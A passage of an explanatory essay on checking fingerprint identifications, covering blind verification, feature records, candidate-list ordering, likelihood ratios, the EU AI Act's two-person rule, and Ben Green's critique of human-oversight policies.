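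More disagreement is useful only if the second examiner is often right. Scurich and Albright themselves call for research on how well blind verification works. Informed verification also has some value, since second examiners in the Miami-Dade study accepted no false identifications, although they made only 15 decisions about them. Informed verification is probably good at catching clerical errors but poor at catching a mistaken interpretation that the first examiner's notes make persuasive.

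A blind check can also lose its value if one examiner later talks the other into agreeing. The Inspector General had recommended that new examiners decide disputed cases. The FBI still has the two examiners discuss their differences, but it now requires a written record of every dispute and a blind verification of any identification that results.

Rules that concentrate on identifications leave most false exclusions unchecked. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, other examiners repeated 15% of false exclusions and no false identifications. If a blind verifier caught errors at those rates, the work needed to catch each one would depend heavily on the mixture of pairs:

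| Share of pairs from the same finger | Identifications checked per error caught | Exclusions checked per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| One in five, as in the test | 78 | 80 |
| One in 20 | 17 | About 370 |

Checking every exclusion from long candidate lists would therefore take a lot of work. Checking exclusions of people detectives already had good reason to suspect would take much less work per error found, because more of those pairs of prints come from the same finger.

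England and Wales have had a statutory code of practice from the Forensic Science Regulator since October 2023, while American laboratories generally adopt OSAC's standards voluntarily. Neither system requires blind verification of every comparison.

### Recording features before the comparison

FBI examiners must now finish and document their analysis of a latent print before they look at any exemplar. They mark its features on a photograph. If they rely on other features during the comparison, they mark those on a second photograph, so the first remains a record of what they saw before the comparison. The rule should expose the kind of error made in the Mayfield case, where the first examiner changed five of his seven original markings after seeing Mayfield's print.

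Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) asked 170 examiners to mark fingerprint features during both analysis and comparison. In about 90% of identifications, the examiner added or deleted minutiae after seeing the exemplar. Only one identification in the study was false, so a change does not by itself indicate an error, and a ban on changes would block many correct identifications.

In the one false identification, the examiner had added almost all of the matching minutiae during the comparison. A reviewer could therefore check what share of the matching minutiae the examiner added at that stage, instead of whether anything changed. However, one error is too little evidence to set a limit on that share, and the study did not test whether keeping a record makes examiners more accurate.

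The FBI does not tell examiners in its written rules to give late features less weight, although it urges caution in its training materials. The record therefore helps a reviewer only if someone compares the two photographs.

The main drawback is the time required, much of which laboratories spend on searches that produce no possible match. The Inspector General had suggested letting examiners take a preliminary look at the candidates before completing the record, but the FBI made no such exception. If a record takes 10 minutes and 200 of 1,000 searches produce a possible match, the laboratory spends 167 hours on records, 133 of them on the other 800 searches.

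Records can also document doubts that the final category omits. The Inspector General wanted examiners to answer "inconclusive" when they could not tell whether a difference came from distortion. The FBI objected that this would encourage comparisons of unreliable prints. FBI examiners use "inconclusive" only when the exemplar is inadequate, and change the latent print's status to "no value" if the print itself is the problem.

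If a laboratory calls a print worthless and police later find the person who left it, the laboratory may have to identify that person from the same print, and prosecutors may have to tell the defence about the earlier assessment. An earlier inconclusive comparison with somebody else would cause much less difficulty.

### Changing what the candidate list shows

A laboratory can also hide information from the first examiner. The Dutch police already leave names off the candidate list, which shows the exemplar, a file number and a score. Gibb and Riemen report that the force is considering removing the score and shuffling the order, but say this needs more research. The aim is to keep examiners from accepting the wrong person because the software ranked that person first, or from missing the right person by checking lower candidates too quickly.

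Experiments so far give only limited support for shuffling the candidates. Dror and Wertheim concluded that a candidate's position affected examiners, especially in quick comparisons. This pattern did not reappear when they changed the scores and order as well. False identifications also clustered near the top of the list, but the software may have put the most misleading prints there.

Shuffling the candidate list also discards useful information. With a good program, the right person is usually first if they are on the list, and the gap between the top two scores helps show whether the first candidate is right. An examiner who ignores the ranking and the score gap has to treat strong and weak candidates alike.

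The loss of time may be smaller than it seems. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 searches, each producing a list of 20 candidates, and the right person is on 200 of the lists and in first place on 95% of those. Suppose also that examiners make no errors and stop as soon as they make an identification.

| Order of the list | Comparisons when the right person is listed | Comparisons when they are not | Total |
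|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 300 | 16,000 | 16,300 |
| Shuffled | 2,100 | 16,000 | 18,100 |

Shuffling the candidate list makes successful searches seven times as long but adds only 11% to the total across all searches, because when the right person is missing, examiners have to read the whole list whether or not it is shuffled. If the laboratory requires them to compare every candidate, shuffling adds no comparisons.

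A laboratory can also withhold the scores until the examiner has reached a conclusion. A supervisor could then look at them and order another check if the gap is small. A high score would add more support to the examiner's opinion this way, because it could not have influenced that opinion. The score and the opinion would still not be fully independent, since both depend on the same ridges. No experiment has yet tested this arrangement on candidate lists from a database as large as the FBI's.

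### Measuring the strength of a match

A likelihood ratio could give examiners better guidance than a raw similarity score. It compares how probable the observed similarity is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = probability if the prints share a source / probability if they have different sources

A ratio of 1,000 means that the similarity is 1,000 times as probable if the same finger left both prints as if different fingers did. A ratio below 1 is evidence that different fingers left them. Calculating the ratio should help catch cases where an examiner gives too much weight to features that many people share.

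*Likelihood Ratio Model in AFIS* (Ray, 2025) describes a method under development at IDEMIA, where Ray works. The program digitally distorts the suspect's exemplar to make 500,000 artificial latent prints, imitating the ways a finger can twist or press on a surface. It makes another 500,000 from the 99 most similar other fingers in the database. AFIS then measures how far each artificial print differs from the real latent print. The likelihood ratio is high if many of the suspect's artificial prints come very close to the real one and few of the others do.

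IDEMIA tested this on 207 latent prints, using different numbers of minutiae from each. It compared each latent print with its true source and with the highest-scoring finger from another person.

| Minutiae used | Close non-matches with a ratio above 1 | True sources with a ratio below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18% | 28% |
| 9 | 17% | 11% |
| 10 | 22% | 6% |
| 11 | 16% | 0% |
| 12 | 9% | 0% |
| 13 | 17% | 2% |

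More minutiae made the method much better at recognising true sources, but did not steadily reduce the share of close non-matches that it wrongly favoured. Ray concludes that a ratio above 1 is not enough to support an identification and that the method needs a higher threshold. These percentages also don't show how strong the misleading results were, which matters because a ratio of 2 for the wrong person would carry little weight but a ratio of a million could lead to their conviction.

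The test may treat the two groups differently because a qualified examiner marked the corresponding minutiae for the true sources, while AFIS marked them for the close non-matches. The same software both finds the close non-matches and measures their similarity, so any weakness that makes two prints look alike to it may affect both steps.

Mathematics provides one check on whether such ratios are correct. If they are, their average over comparisons of prints from different sources can be no more than 1. Therefore, no more than one in *k* of those comparisons can have a ratio of *k* or higher, because otherwise these results alone would push the average above 1. For example, at most one in 1,000 such comparisons should have a ratio of 1,000 or more.

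This limit applies to people drawn at random from the relevant population. IDEMIA chose the most similar finger in its database, so the 17% in the table does not prove that its ratios are wrong. A full validation would need random pairs to check the scale, and close non-matches to show how the method performs when an examiner is most likely to need it. By the 3/n rule, confirming the one-in-1,000 limit would take about 3,000 independent comparisons, none of which produced a ratio that high.

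Even a correct ratio does not give the probability that a suspect left the print. That also depends on the odds before anyone compared the prints:

odds after the comparison = likelihood ratio × odds before it

If a suspect is one of a million people who are equally likely to have left a print, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises the odds that the suspect left it from about one in a million to about one in 100. A juror who took the ratio to mean odds of 10,000 to one would overstate them by a factor of a million.

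Ray says IDEMIA needs police partners for a full validation because it lacks large datasets of its own. Laboratories would also have to set thresholds and train examiners to explain the results in court. Until then, the method might be more useful for selecting risky comparisons for blind verification than as trial evidence.

### Two people under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires human checks on remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for faces in camera footage. An organisation may not act on an identification from such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check should catch false matches, but it also takes another reviewer's time and probably causes some additional correct matches to be rejected.

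The article does not explicitly require either person to be unaware of the other's conclusion. "Separately" could mean that each must examine the images independently, or only that each must give their own approval. Under the second reading, the check would resemble the FBI's ordinary verification more than its blind one.

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities do not have to follow the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove much of the rule's effect, because these authorities are likely to be among the main users of such systems.

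It is unclear whether the rule covers latent print searches. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, "typically at a distance", by comparing their biometric data with a database. Fingerprints count as biometric data under the Act, and someone who leaves a print on a window takes no active part in the search. However, they left the print by touching the surface, which is arguably not "at a distance", and the Act's introductory text mainly describes systems that observe several people at once. An agency could also argue that AFIS only proposes candidates and that the examiner makes the identification.

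The two-person rule probably does not apply to tenprint searches, since the person places their fingers on the scanner. The Act also excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as the scanners in Indian ration shops. The rule may therefore cover latent print searches, which examiners already review, but not fingerprint searches that run without human review.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so no operating records yet show whether the second person catches errors. The FBI's tests suggest that an independent second examiner would catch most false fingerprint identifications, but they provide little evidence about two officials who compare faces and know each other's answers.

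### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are often unable to do what the policies require. They follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice and fail to notice biased results. Relying on them anyway can make a flawed system seem acceptable, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who made the final decision.

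Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that justification to public review. He does not propose removing people from these decisions.

The first part of his argument does not fit latent print examiners well. They wrongly accepted only 0.2% of the nonmated pairs in the FBI's 2025 test, so they correct nearly all of the wrong candidates that software offers them. Much of the research behind Green's argument concerns predictions that people cannot reliably check, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a fingerprint examiner can check a candidate by looking at the ridges.

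His argument is much stronger for people whom the software leaves out. In Houston's planted cases, nearly all of the missed sources were absent from the candidate list, so no examiner could have found them there. An agency could not justify a weak search program by pointing out that experts review every result, because that review protects against false identifications, not misses. Retesting refused banknotes has a similar gap, because a counterfeit that the first machine accepts never reaches the second.

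The Mayfield case supports Green's point about legitimacy. Two more FBI examiners and an outside expert endorsed the initial, mistaken identification, and each endorsement made it harder to doubt. Blind verification might have reduced this effect, but a blind verifier who made the same mistake would have made the identification look even more reliable.

Proficiency tests can also create unearned confidence, because courts hear about the results. Scurich and Albright report that error rates on a major supplier's firearms tests are generally 1% or less, and that the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make proficiency tests easier. On a harder test that the supplier issued in 2023, 19% of answers about three similar bullets from the wrong gun were false identifications. The low error rates on the earlier tests may have been due more to easy tests than to the examiners'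 skill.

An oversight rule can also stop working without anyone deciding to end it. After the Mayfield error, Justice Department lawyers began sending the FBI Laboratory a monthly list of prisoners awaiting execution so that it could recheck any fingerprint work in their cases. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the laboratory searched its files for 347 names, identified 11 cases in which it had examined prints, and found no errors. Some lists arrived only a day or two before the first execution on them.

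The lists stopped in early 2008, when the employee who prepared them went on leave and nobody took over the work. The laboratory asked what had happened but received no reply. It later searched for the names of 144 prisoners executed between March 2008 and February 2011 and found that it had handled evidence in 15 of their cases. It had already reviewed two of these cases. It reviewed the other 13 after the executions and found no errors.

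Green's remedy would require institutions to measure how well their human checks work, as well as their software. This is easier for a postal service, which can have a second person key a sample of addresses, than for a police laboratory, which has to plant test prints among its real cases. The remedy also requires comparing the software with the realistic alternative. If police have a latent print and no suspect, the alternative to AFIS is usually no search, because nobody can compare 200 million records by hand. An agency could reasonably use an imperfect program in that situation if it measured how often its examiners accepted the wrong person and how often the program left out the right one.
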